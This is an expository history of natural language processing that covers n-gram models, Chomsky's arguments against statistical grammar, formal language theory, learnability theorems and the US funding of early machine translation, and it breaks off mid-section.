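# Rule-based and statistical language processing, from Chomsky and the ALPAC report to neural networks

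## Rules, statistics and the first plans for machine translation

Natural language processing is the branch of computing that deals with human language, including translation, speech transcription and answering questions in ordinary words. Since the late 1940s its researchers have disagreed over how a computer should acquire knowledge of a language. Some wrote grammars and dictionaries for the computer to follow, while others had it find patterns in large quantities of text. The dispute involved Noam Chomsky, the American linguist whose theory of grammar reshaped linguistics from the 1950s onward. It also involved the US government, which funded early research on machine translation (translation by computer) and stopped most of that funding after a critical report in 1966 from a committee known as ALPAC.

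Language processing moved from rules to learning from text in two steps, which popular accounts tend to run together. Around 1990, translation researchers began to replace rules with statistics, which at the time meant counting words and turning the counts into probabilities. Neural networks replaced these counting methods only in the mid-2010s.

### One verb, three methods

Suppose a computer has to choose between "is" and "are" to continue the sentence "The keys to the cabinet ...". English speakers mostly pick "are" without thinking, because the keys are the subject. The choice is harder for a machine because "cabinet", a singular noun, stands right beside the verb. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) used this example to test neural networks, and it distinguishes between the older methods just as well.

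A rule-based system, also known as a symbolic system, processes language with explicit rules and dictionaries that people write. For this job somebody first has to enter the words in a dictionary ("keys": noun, plural; "cabinet": noun, singular) and then write a small grammar, perhaps like this:

1. A noun phrase consists of "the", a noun and, optionally, a prepositional phrase.
2. A prepositional phrase consists of a preposition and a noun phrase.
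3. A sentence consists of a noun phrase, which is its subject, and a verb.
4. The verb is plural if the subject's own noun, the one outside any prepositional phrase, is plural. Otherwise it is singular.

The program first parses the words, which means it works out their structure from the grammar. Rule 2 makes "to the cabinet" a prepositional phrase, and rule 1 makes the whole string a noun phrase whose main noun is "keys". Rule 4 then gives "are", based on "keys" and not on "cabinet", which is inside the smaller phrase. The verb would still be "are" if the cabinet were in the office by the stairs on the second floor.

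These four rules leave out much of English. Linzen and colleagues took their test sentences from Wikipedia, and one has the subject "conservation refugees". Rule 1 doesn't allow two nouns in a row, so the grammar needs another rule for compounds, in which the last noun determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Another sentence contains "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy", which treats a plural as a single amount, so rule 4 gives the wrong verb. Linguists can add a rule for each such case, but as Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) point out in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, none has yet written a grammar from which a rule-following machine could generate anything near the full range of English.

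A statistical system dispenses with the grammar. Its behaviour depends on probabilities estimated from counts in a corpus, which is a collection of text or speech that serves as data. The simplest kind is the n-gram model, which predicts each word from the n-1 words before it. With n = 2, the bigram model, it looks back one word, and the formula is

P(w2 | w1) = count(w1 w2) / count(w1)

The left side is the probability that the next word is w2, given that the present word is w1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of a standard textbook, estimate such probabilities from a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so P(am | I) = 2/3. "Do" follows it once, so P(do | I) = 1/3. Training consists only of this counting and dividing. In a real corpus of 9,332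 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley, "I" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, which gives 0.33. Multiplying such probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence (about 0.000031 for "I want English food"). Any model that assigns probabilities to sequences of words, whether or not it uses n-grams, is a language model.

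Suppose a bigram model has to choose between "is" and "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". In an invented corpus, "cabinet" occurs 1,000 times, followed by "is" 40 times and by "are" twice. The bigram probabilities are 0.04 and 0.002, so the model picks "is". More text of the same sort would only reinforce the wrong choice, because the calculation ignores "keys". A 5-gram model uses the four preceding words, which include "keys" here but not in "the keys to the old oak cabinet". Linzen and colleagues quote a sentence about a building "on the far right that's quite old and run down", in which ten words separate the subject from its verb. An n-gram model would need n = 12 to connect the two. Since English subjects can be any length, no fixed n is enough.

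### Word pairs that never occur

As n grows, a text covers a smaller share of the possible word sequences. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, counting punctuation marks, and have a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows 844 million word pairs, of which Shakespeare used about 300,000, so 99.96% never occur, according to the lecture slides *Generalization and zeros*. It allows about 7 × 10^17 sequences of four words.

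Most of the missing pairs are nonsense, but many are good English. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a corpus contains "ruby" and "slippers" but not "ruby slippers". The formula then gives the pair a probability of zero. Any sentence containing the pair also gets a probability of zero, because a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pairs.

The remedy is smoothing, which takes a little probability from the pairs that did occur and spreads it over those that did not. The crudest version adds one to every count, and so adds the size of the vocabulary to every denominator. In the Berkeley corpus, with its vocabulary of 1,446 words, this cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 608/927, or 0.66, to 609/2,373, or 0.26, which is far too much. Better versions fall back on shorter contexts, so that if three words have never occurred together, the model uses its counts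 for the last two. With smoothing, n-gram models worked very well for decades. But smoothing cannot carry evidence from one word to another. To an n-gram model, "ruby" and "red" are unrelated labels, and a thousand occurrences of "red slippers" have no bearing on "ruby slippers".

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training on examples adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. During training, words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists, so examples containing one word also affect how the network handles similar words.

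Linzen and colleagues built a small network of this kind, with 50 numbers to represent each word and 50 units that it updated after each word of a sentence. They trained it on about 121,500 sentence openings from Wikipedia, each of which stopped just before a verb. The network predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural, and the training program compared the prediction with the writer's verb and adjusted the connection strengths slightly to reduce the error. Nobody supplied a grammar or marked which noun was the subject. On about 1.21 million new sentences, the network was wrong 0.83% of the time.

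That figure makes the network look better than it is, because most sentences are easy. A network that received only the nouns, in order, got about 95% of them right. The hard sentences are those like the cabinet example, where the nearest noun differs in number from the subject. A program that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would get all of these wrong. The network's error rate on them was between 5% and 7%, rising to 17.6% when there were four misleading nouns between the subject and the verb.

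This network was trained directly to tell singular from plural. When the same researchers trained one only to predict the next word, it did much worse, and they concluded that word prediction alone would not teach agreement. Later models did learn agreement this way. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied the Pythia models, a family of openly available networks trained only to predict text. They counted an item as correct only if the model chose both "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Ten copies of one model, each starting from different random settings, reached a median of 96.9% within the first 2% of training. In a larger Pythia model, the researchers then found a few parts that account for most of the effect. Ten units respond strongly to a plural subject, a single component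 carries that signal to the place where the verb is due, and eight more units there raise or lower the scores of the two verb forms. Together these parts do what rule 4 does, though nobody wrote the rule into the model.

It works imperfectly, and the median score slipped to 91.7% by the end of training, but the contrast with the word pairs is striking. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) taught a pair of invented nouns to two language models that also accept images. The captions gave no hint of number, so only the pictures, which showed one creature or several, distinguished singular from plural. A bigram model would have had only zero counts to use in choosing a verb. The two models still chose the right verb more often than chance, though less often as the number of misleading nouns increased.

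Neural language models also learn from a corpus and output probabilities, so they are statistical in a loose sense. But the history only makes sense if "statistical" is used more narrowly, for systems based on counts.

### Weaver's memorandum

Predicting text from counts is older than the computer. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov sorted 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants and calculated how likely a vowel was after the one or two letters before it. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, applied the method to English words in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). His *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes an experiment in which a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, hearing the right answer after each mistake, and got 89 of 129 letters (69%) right. In a further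 test, the first guess was right 60% of the time when the guesser had the previous 14 letters and 80% of the time with the previous 100. Shannon's explanation was that anyone who speaks a language has, without realising it, "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language". The improvement with longer context also shows how much accuracy a model loses by using only the previous word or two.

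Warren Weaver, a mathematician who knew Shannon's work well, directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity that funded research. On 15 July 1949 he finished a twelve-page memorandum, *Translation*, and sent it to about 30 acquaintances. Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, calls it probably the most influential early publication on machine translation.

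Weaver opened with a story from the war. A mathematician who had learned Turkish in Istanbul wrote a message of about 100 words in Turkish, replaced the letters that English lacks, and enciphered it. A colleague with a new deciphering technique worked on it for a day and thought he had failed, but his string of letters was the Turkish text once somebody divided it into words and made small corrections. He did not know Turkish, or that the message was in Turkish. Weaver inferred that languages share statistical regularities deep enough to be useful. The evidence was weaker than he supposed because, according to Hutchins (1997) in *Fifty Years of the Computer and Translation*, the decipherer relied on English letter frequencies, which happened to match those of the simplified Turkish.

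Weaver had been considering machine translation for some years. In March 1947 he wrote to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that he looked at a Russian article as something "really written in English, but it has been coded in some strange symbols". Wiener thought the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for this to work. In 1948 the British researchers Richard Richens and Andrew Booth tested a method that split words into stems and endings and looked each up in a dictionary. Its output for the French for "it is not surprising" included "not is not/step astonish", with both "not" and "step" given because "pas" can mean either.

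Weaver made four proposals for getting past word-by-word substitution. The most practical concerned words with several meanings. "Fast" can mean "rapid" or "motionless", and a reader can't tell which from the word alone, but the meaning becomes clear if the reader can also see N words on either side and N is large enough. Weaver said that statistical research could determine how large N has to be. He also saw that storing every possible phrase of that length was impractical, which is an early form of the n-gram problem.

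Weaver then appealed to logic. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a machine of a certain design could draw any valid conclusion from a finite set of premises. Weaver argued that translation was therefore formally solvable to the extent that written language was logical. The machine in the theorem was a network of idealised nerve cells, a forerunner of the neural network, but Weaver was interested only in its logic. His third proposal was to treat translation as code-breaking. If a Chinese book was an English book in the "Chinese code", then Shannon's mathematics might apply to it, and one should expect a translation with a predictable percentage of error, not a perfect one.

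Weaver liked his last proposal best. He pictured people in separate tall towers who shout to one another with little success, then go downstairs and find that the towers share one great open basement. Translation from Chinese to Arabic might likewise go down to "the real but as yet undiscovered universal language" and come back up into Arabic. He admitted that this would take a tremendous amount of work on the logical structure of languages.

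Weaver's memorandum contains both sides of the later quarrel, and he saw no conflict between them. He described code-breaking as a special case of the search for what languages have in common. His readers were quicker to take sides. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, Abraham Kaplan took up the statistical suggestion. He found in 1950 that one or two words on each side were the most practical context for settling a word's meaning in mathematical texts. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom the Massachusetts Institute of Technology appointed in 1951 to study machine translation, was deeply sceptical of the statistical approach. *First Steps in Mechanical Translation* (Hutchins, 1997) reports his objection that counts of common words might let a machine translate 90% of a text, but the remaining words would be the least predictable and would carry most of the information. This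 was a good objection to the statistics of 1951, and the table of Shakespeare's missing word pairs shows the same problem.

### Six dates

The change from rules to counts and the change from counts to neural networks belong to different decades:

- 1949: Weaver circulates his memorandum. Research groups form within a few years, and the first public demonstration of machine translation follows in 1954.
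- 1957: Chomsky publishes *Syntactic Structures*. His case against word-by-word probability models leads many linguists to ignore statistics for decades, in Jurafsky and Martin's account.
- 1966: ALPAC reports that machine translation is slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation. Research on it in the United States virtually ends for over a decade, as Hutchins (2005) recounts in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*.
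- Late 1980s: Money for expert systems, programs built from specialists' hand-written rules, falls away in what many call an "AI winter". Researchers at IBM, where n-gram models had been in use for speech recognition since the 1970s, try translating by purely statistical methods.
- 1990: The IBM group sets out its approach in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, and the move from rules to statistics gathers pace. The method rests on counts from translated texts and involves no neural network.
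- Mid-2010s: Neural networks replace the count-based systems in translation and in language modelling, about 25 years after the statistical turn.

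## Chomsky's argument that statistics cannot describe grammar

Bar-Hillel expected word counts to fail on the rare words that carry most of a text's information. Chomsky had a more basic objection. He thought counts were the wrong kind of evidence about grammar, however many one had. He made this argument at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in a conference paper, *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), and again in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), a short book based on his lecture notes for undergraduate scientists and engineers. Bar-Hillel read the book in manuscript.

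Chomsky defined a language as a set of sentences, and its grammar as a finite device that produces all of those sentences and nothing else. This is the idea behind generative grammar. A grammar cannot be a list of sentences, because the set is infinite, or a corpus, because speakers constantly recognise new sentences as English. He tested proposed grammars on clear cases. For example, a grammar of English must produce "John ate a sandwich" and must not produce "Sandwich a ate John". Linguists can then use the simplest grammar that handles the clear cases to classify doubtful strings.

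He then asked what kind of device could do this for English. He argued against machines with a fixed amount of memory and, separately, against counting word sequences. Later accounts often treat these as one argument.

### Nested pairs

The memory argument concerns finite-state models, which produce a sentence word by word and remember only which of finitely many states they are in. The machine in Chomsky's example produces "the" and can then add "old" any number of times, returning to the same state each time. Next it produces either "man", which leads to a state that allows only "comes", or "men", which leads to one that allows only "come". A machine with a handful of states can therefore produce infinitely many sentences. Attaching a probability to each step gives the kind of source Shannon studied, but adds no new sentences.

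Every n-gram model is finite-state, because its state is the last n-1 words. But some finite-state models are not n-gram models, as Chomsky showed with a three-state machine whose strings begin and end with the same letter, "a" or "c", with any number of b's in between. No n-gram model can match the two ends once there are more b's than fit in its window. A finite-state machine can, by using one state for strings that began with "a" and another for strings that began with "c". Agreement in "the keys to the cabinet are" can be handled the same way, with one set of states for singular subjects and another for plural ones, so finite-state models can handle the agreement sentences that n-gram models cannot.

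A machine with a finite number of states cannot handle unlimited nesting. An example is the language a^n b^n, whose sentences are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, with some number of a's followed by exactly as many b's. Suppose a machine with ten states produces ten a's followed by ten b's. There are eleven moments from the start until after the tenth "a", so the machine must be in the same state at two of them, say after the fourth "a" and after the seventh. After the fourth "a" it can therefore continue as it did after the seventh, which produces seven a's followed by ten b's, a string that is not in the language. A machine with more states fails in the same way on longer strings.

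Chomsky carried this over to English with three frames, in which S stands for any declarative sentence: "If S, then S", "Either S, or S" and "The man who said that S, is arriving today". Each has a word that depends on an earlier one, so "or" cannot replace "then" in the first frame and "are" cannot replace "is" in the last. Each completed frame is itself a sentence, so it can fill a slot in another: "If either the man who said that it would rain is arriving today or the train is late, then we should wait." The machine has to complete the pairs in reverse order, with "is", "or" and finally "then". If nothing limits the depth of nesting, English contains the pattern that no finite-state machine can handle, and Chomsky concluded that English is not a finite-state language.

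He called this only a rough indication of how a proof would go, and referred readers to the 1956 paper for the rigorous version. Pullum (2011), in *On the mathematical foundations of Syntactic Structures*, argues that the 1956 paper contains no rigorous proof. Its key definition was faulty, and Chomsky changed it in the 1965 reprint. The English pairs are also less strict than the argument requires. For example, "If it rains, we leave" has no "then", and "either" often appears without "or".

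The argument also has a logical gap, because a finite-state language can contain a subset that is not finite-state. For example, a machine with one state can generate the set of all strings of a's and b's, which contains a^n b^n. Finding nested pairs in English therefore does not prove that English is not finite-state, unless the method used to extract them would leave any finite-state language finite-state.

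Textbooks usually repair the argument with relative clauses. They consider only the English sentences that consist of "the man", any number of repetitions of "the woman", any number of repetitions of "knew", and then "died". A finite-state machine can check this template, so if English were a finite-state language, the sentences that fit the template would form one too. But those sentences ("The man the woman knew died", "The man the woman the woman knew knew died") have equal numbers of "the woman" and "knew", which is a^n b^n again.

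The repaired argument still depends on English having no limit to nesting, although few people can follow even the second of those sentences. Chomsky replied that a fixed limit would make English finite-state, but that the resulting grammar would be little better than a list. That is a judgement about which description is worth having, and it can't be settled mathematically. A machine that only has to handle sentences people use may work well enough with a limit.

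### The hierarchy of grammars

A different kind of rule handles a^n b^n easily:

Z → ab  
Z → aZb

The arrow means "rewrite as". Starting from Z, the second rule gives aZb and then aaZbb, and the first rule finishes with aaabbb. Each step adds one a and one b, so their numbers stay equal. Z never appears in a finished string. Categories such as "noun phrase" play the same part in a grammar of English, and the steps that produce a sentence form a tree that shows its phrases. Chomsky saw a further advantage in how such a grammar handles ambiguity. "They are flying planes" can mean that some people are piloting planes or that some specks on the horizon are planes in flight, and a simple grammar of this kind assigns it two trees, one for each meaning. There is no obvious reason for a finite-state model to produce it in two ways.

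The idea of rewriting strings by rule came from the logician Emil Post, who had used it to formalise mathematical proof. Pullum points out that *Syntactic Structures* doesn't cite him. Chomsky's contribution was to compare types of grammar by the languages they can generate. *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959), also by Chomsky, arranged them in the order now known as the Chomsky hierarchy, in which each type includes the languages of the types above it in this table:

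| Type of grammar | Form of the rules | Example of a language |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state | A category becomes a word, with at most one category after it | "the man comes", "the old man comes", "the old old man comes" ... |
| Context-free | A category becomes any sequence of categories or words, whatever surrounds it | a^n b^n |
| Context-sensitive | As above, but a rule may apply only between certain neighbours, and never shortens the string | a^m b^n c^m d^n |
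| Unrestricted | Any string becomes any other string | The text of every computer program that eventually stops |

Linguists have disagreed widely about which class of grammar can describe human languages. Kornai cites a claim from 1969 that they are finite-state and another from 1979 that even unrestricted grammars cannot cover them. Chomsky wrote in 1956 that he did not know whether English was beyond the range of phrase structure grammars.

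The best evidence that some language goes beyond context-free grammar came from Swiss German, in which a subordinate clause can put all its objects first and then all its verbs in the same order. *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language* (Shieber, 1985) gives the clause "mer em Hans es huus hälfed aastriiche", literally "we Hans the house helped paint", meaning "we helped Hans paint the house". Hans goes with "helped" and the house with "paint", so lines joining each object to its verb cross, whereas lines from "if" to "then" and "either" to "or" would nest. Case also shows which object goes with which verb, since the verb for "help" needs a dative object ("em Hans") and the verb for "let" needs an accusative one ("de Hans"). Shieber interviewed four native speakers separately about 62 clauses in shuffled order. They agreed on the vast majority, and they rejected the wrong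 case even in clauses with several verbs.

Shieber's proof includes the extraction step that Chomsky's lacked. It selects the clauses that fit a finite-state template: accusative objects, then dative objects, then a few fixed words, then verbs of letting, then verbs of helping. Grammatical clauses of this shape have as many "let" verbs as accusative objects and as many "help" verbs as dative ones. No context-free grammar generates this pattern, a^m b^n c^m d^n, because context-free rules can nest pairs but cannot make them cross. Selecting sentences from a context-free language with a finite-state template always produces another context-free language, so Swiss German cannot be context-free.

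Shieber's argument depends on the case endings. Dutch has the same crossing order, but Kallmeyer (2011) explains in *Natural Languages and CFG* that nothing in the Dutch words marks which noun belongs to which verb. The strings show only equal numbers of nouns and verbs, which a context-free grammar can generate. Shieber's argument also requires unlimited depth of embedding, as Chomsky's did, and he gives the same reply to doubters, that a cap on depth would make every language finite-state, or even finite. He did not claim that his result makes Swiss German hard to parse, and a program can analyse these clauses in time proportional to their length.

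### Transformations

Chomsky didn't have the Swiss German evidence in the 1950s, and he argued for going beyond phrase structure on grounds of simplicity. One of his examples was verb phrases such as "has been taking", where "have" determines the ending of the next verb ("been") and "be" determines the ending of the one after ("taking"). His phrase-structure rules produce "have + en" and "be + ing" as optional units, and one additional rule moves each ending after the verb that follows it. "Have + en + be + ing + take" then becomes "have been taking".

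Passives gave him his best-known case. A grammar has to allow "John admires sincerity" and exclude "sincerity admires John". If the same rules also produce passives, they have to state all such restrictions a second time, in reverse, so as to allow "sincerity is admired by John". Chomsky left passives out of the phrase-structure rules and derived them from active sentences:

NP1 – Aux – V – NP2 becomes NP2 – Aux + be + en – V – by + NP1

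NP is a noun phrase, Aux the tense and any auxiliary verbs, and V the main verb. "The man – past – eat – the food" becomes "the food – past + be + en – eat – by the man", which the rule for endings turns into "the food was eaten by the man". Chomsky called rules of this kind transformations, because they rearrange whole trees. Phrase-structure rules would produce the forms behind a small "kernel" of simple active statements, and transformations would turn these into passives, questions and complex sentences. Transformations also accounted for an ambiguity that trees alone cannot explain. Chomsky's example, "the shooting of the hunters", has one tree but can come from either "hunters shoot" or "they shoot the hunters".

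Transformations do describe passives more economically, but Pullum finds other parts of Chomsky's case careless. Chomsky claimed that phrase-structure rules couldn't reverse the order of two elements, but his definition allowed rules that apply only in a given context, and three such rules can turn AB into BA. His rule for joining phrases with "and" also wrongly allows "I think Xavier and Yves is eligible".

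In 1973, as Levelt (2008) recounts, Stanley Peters and Robert Ritchie proved that the version of transformational grammar in Chomsky's 1965 book *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* has the power of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Because the theory can describe any set of strings a computer could list, it explains very little about what makes human languages special. Parsing programs also needed a lot of computation to run transformations in reverse.

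Chomsky wrote that a grammar is neutral between speaker and hearer, and that it describes a set of sentences without specifying how to produce or analyse a particular one.

### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

The argument against counting appears in both works. Chomsky asked readers to compare two strings:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

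Both are nonsense, yet any English speaker recognises that only the first is grammatical. Speakers read it with normal sentence intonation and remember it more easily, while they read the second like a list of unrelated words. A sentence can therefore be grammatical without being meaningful, and Chomsky argued that it need not be probable either. He thought it fair to assume that no part of either string had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would rule out both on identical grounds. He concluded that such models offer "no particular insight" into some basic questions about syntax.

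The argument works against n-gram models that use raw counts. These models give both strings a score of zero, as they do the sentences with "ruby slippers". But the zero comes from one way of estimating probabilities, and better ways already existed. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, notes that I. J. Good had published a smoothing method, developed with Alan Turing, in 1953.

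Smoothing alone does not let a bigram model tell the two strings apart, though. For word pairs it has not seen, the model has only the frequencies of single words, and both strings contain the same five words, so their scores are similar. To distinguish them, a model needs some way to treat a new pair as similar to pairs it has seen.

Pereira used one of the simplest models that can do this. It inserts a hidden class c between each word x and the next word y:

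P(y | x) = sum over all classes c of P(c | x) × P(y | c)

The current word makes some classes likelier than others, and each class makes some next words likelier than others. Pereira trained the model on newspaper text with 16 classes, without specifying what the classes were. Training started from a guess, worked out which classes would best account for each observed word pair, revised the probabilities accordingly, and repeated. For Shakespeare's vocabulary, the model would have about 930,000 probabilities, against 844 million for a table of every word pair. Because the model is too small to memorise word pairs, words that occur in similar contexts have to share classes, so the probability of "green" after "colorless" depends partly on what follows similar words. Pereira found the grammatical order about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal.

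This refutes the claim that every statistical model must treat the two strings alike. It doesn't refute everything in the passage. In a footnote, Chomsky had considered models based on sequences of word classes and objected to strings like "the man who ... are here". The opening words can begin a good sentence and the closing words can end one, but no good sentence has both. Pereira's model looks back one word, so it has no means of detecting the clash. It is still a finite-state model, and everything about nested pairs applies to it. (The neural networks that Yao and colleagues studied look back much further.)

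Pereira's comparison also controls for vocabulary and length, because the two strings contain the same words. When strings differ in these ways, probability is a poor guide to grammar. A long, odd but grammatical sentence will be less probable than a short, common mistake. Probabilities also mix facts about the world with facts about the language. Manning (2003) thinks Chomsky was wrong about the zeros, but *Probabilistic syntax* lists among Chomsky's other arguments that "New York" is more common in text than "Dayton, Ohio" for no linguistic reason. A statistical model can therefore contain a great deal of information about grammar without its probabilities measuring grammaticality.

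In a footnote, Chomsky made a more cautious claim than the one later readers attributed to him. He wrote that once the grammar of a language is known, statistical studies of how people use the language could be "quite rewarding". He did not rule out a more elaborate link between statistics and syntax, but he knew of no proposal without obvious flaws.

### Learning a grammar from sentences alone

Whether a learner can find the right grammar from examples is a separate question from whether a statistical model can describe grammar. In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky thought it unreasonable to expect linguistic theory to supply a mechanical method for constructing a grammar from a corpus, and asked only for a way to decide which of two proposed grammars was better. He was writing about linguists' methods. Lightfoot, who introduced a later edition of the book, notes that Chomsky's earliest texts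 do not discuss grammars as mental systems that childhood experience triggers. Chomsky took up that idea later, and a theorem by the American mathematician E. Mark Gold became a standard reference in the debate over whether grammar can be learned from examples.

Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) considers a learner that receives the sentences of an unknown language one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions. Every sentence of the language eventually appears, and no sentence outside it ever does. After each sentence, the learner guesses a grammar. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always guesses the same correct grammar, even if it doesn't know that it has succeeded. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever the order of the sentences. Gold proved that no class containing all the finite languages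 and at least one infinite language is learnable from positive examples alone.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a learner could learn every finite language and also a^n b^n. It first sees "ab" repeated until it guesses {ab}, which it must eventually do because {ab} is a finite language. It then sees "ab" and "aabb" repeated until it guesses {ab, aabb}. Then "aaabbb" is added, and so on forever. The full sequence contains every string of a^n b^n and nothing else, so the learner should settle on a^n b^n, but it changes its guess infinitely often.

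Gold's theorem applies to every class in the Chomsky hierarchy, since even the finite-state languages include every finite language and many infinite ones. So no learner that gets only correct sentences, in an order nobody controls, can be guaranteed to identify every finite-state or context-free language. The learner needs either a smaller set of candidate languages or more informative data. Gold showed that adding labelled examples of non-sentences would be enough, even for all context-sensitive languages.

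The theorem does not show that the narrowing has to be inborn or specific to language. Nor does it require a small set of candidates, because some infinite classes are learnable too. Its standard is also severe, since the learner must find exactly the right language even if an adversary chooses the order of the sentences. Parents do not choose their sentences to mislead children, and the frequencies with which people use different sentences also give the learner information.

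James Horning, a computer scientist at Stanford University, used those frequencies in his dissertation, *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969). Horning assumed that each sentence is drawn independently at random from a probabilistic grammar, one whose rules have probabilities attached. The learner starts with a prior probability for every candidate grammar, higher for simpler ones, and prefers the grammar that best combines a high prior with a good fit to the sentences so far. Horning proved that, for an infinite class of probabilistic context-free grammars, such a learner will almost certainly settle on a correct grammar from positive examples alone.

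When sentences are sampled at random, the absence of a string counts as evidence. Suppose one grammar generates a^n b^n, with probability 1/2 for "ab", 1/4 for "aabb", 1/8 for "aaabbb" and so on. A rival generates only "ab", with probability 2/3, and "aabb", with probability 1/3. Each time one of these two short strings appears, the rival gains by a factor of 4/3. After twenty sentences with nothing longer, the data are about 315 times as probable under the rival. If the language really is a^n b^n, random sampling will almost certainly soon produce a longer string and rule out the rival, whereas Gold's adversary could withhold such strings for as long as it took to mislead the learner.

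Horning's theorem therefore shows that a lack of negative examples need not prevent a learner from acquiring a grammar from text, if the frequencies are informative. It assumes that the true grammar is among the candidates and that sentences are drawn independently, which real sentences are not. Pereira observes that such results didn't establish how much data a learner would need, and that people interested in language acquisition seem to have ignored them. He adds that computing time is a separate obstacle, since finding the right grammar can take too long for any computer even when there are finitely many candidates and enough text to identify it.

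## How generative grammar entered machine translation, and who paid

Chomsky published *Syntactic Structures* while he held a post on a machine translation project at MIT. Such projects owed much of their funding to a demonstration that did not use his ideas. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed them in English. The story was on the front page of the *New York Times* the next day.

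Léon Dostert of Georgetown University in Washington, who had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, initiated the demonstration. According to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Dostert went to a 1952 MIT conference on machine translation as a sceptic and came away convinced. He thought a small working experiment would achieve more than trying to solve the problem in theory, and persuaded IBM to collaborate.

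### Six rules and 250 words

Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist, prepared a dictionary of 250 stems and endings and six rules for using it. The dictionary entries carried code numbers, which the program used to choose English words and put them in order. The Russian for "major general" is "gyeneral mayor" in the project's spelling. The code on "mayor" made the program look for a particular code on an earlier word. "Gyeneral" had that code, so the program printed the two words in reverse order. Another rule translated "o" as either "about" or "of", depending on the code on the previous word. After "nauka" (science), the program chose "of".

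The program did not identify nouns, verbs or phrases. It chose between at most two English equivalents, using rules that checked only a word or two away. None of the Russian sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. Most followed a few patterns from chemistry, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal", and Hutchins accepts that a bigger dictionary would have let the program translate more sentences of the same patterns. But the general sentences that impressed reporters, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", relied on codes that Garvin had devised for the occasion.

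Dostert compared the experiment to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. He also forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might be translating several languages in important fields, and told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Other researchers thought the publicity premature. Hutchins suspects that Dostert mainly wanted to attract funds, and he succeeded.

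### Twenty million dollars

American officials already worried about the growth of Soviet science, and *The Dostoevsky Machine in Georgetown*, a history of the project, describes machine translation as partly a response to that worry. An appendix to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) adds up what the US government spent on machine translation research:

| Source | Years | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
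| Air Force | 1956–65 | $9,613,000 | 48.5% |
| Army | 1958–65 | $1,322,000 | 6.7% |
| Navy | 1953–65 | $971,600 | 4.9% |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 1954–65 | $6,585,227 | 33.2% |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), direct grants | 1958–63 | $1,314,869 | 6.6% |
| Total | | $19,806,696 | |

ALPAC called these the best estimates available. Each sponsor had decided for itself what counted as translation research. The three armed services, which provided 60% of the money, gave only yearly totals, so the appendix doesn't show which projects received it. The money that can be traced went mainly to these groups:

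| Project | From the NSF | From other agencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown | $106,600 | $1,619,869 (CIA) | $1,726,469 |
| Pennsylvania | $1,362,200 | | $1,362,200 |
| Harvard | $1,054,960 | $206,500 (Air Force) | $1,261,460 |
| MIT | $911,700 | | $911,700 |
| California (Berkeley) | $722,400 | | $722,400 |
| Texas | $613,200 | | $613,200 |
| Ramo-Wooldridge and its successors (a company) | $561,784 | | $561,784 |

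Dostert was a friend of Allen Dulles, the CIA director. According to Hutchins, the CIA at first paid Georgetown about $400,000 over three years through the NSF. ALPAC's list attributes $106,600 of this to the NSF itself. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that Ross Macdonald, who later directed the Georgetown project, called that an error and said all of the money had come from the CIA.

The demonstration was only one reason for the spending. The Navy's figures begin in 1953, and at the 1952 conference a Defense Department official had already said his department would probably pay for projects. The earliest NSF grant on ALPAC's list, $18,700 in October 1954, went to MIT, and Georgetown's first came in June 1956. But the demonstration did help the field spread. Hutchins credits it with prompting new groups in the United States, Britain and Italy, and Soviet researchers began work on translation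 later in 1954. In Texas, the linguist Winfred Lehmann took up the subject in the late 1950s at Dostert's suggestion. Lehmann says in *Early Years* that Dostert "sweetened" the suggestion with a $10,000 grant.

### Working by trial and starting from theory

The Georgetown group examined the codes of the 1954 experiment for a few months and then abandoned them. By January 1957 it had four teams testing different methods in what Dostert called free competition. One team consisted only of A. F. R. Brown, who worked on French. He wrote procedures that translated one sentence, tried them on another, added what was missing and moved on to the next. Other teams analysed grammar, and the project eventually combined one team's analysis of phrases and sentences with Brown's programming techniques. Georgetown had its own linguistic theories, but it judged them by whether they helped to translate the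 next piece of text.

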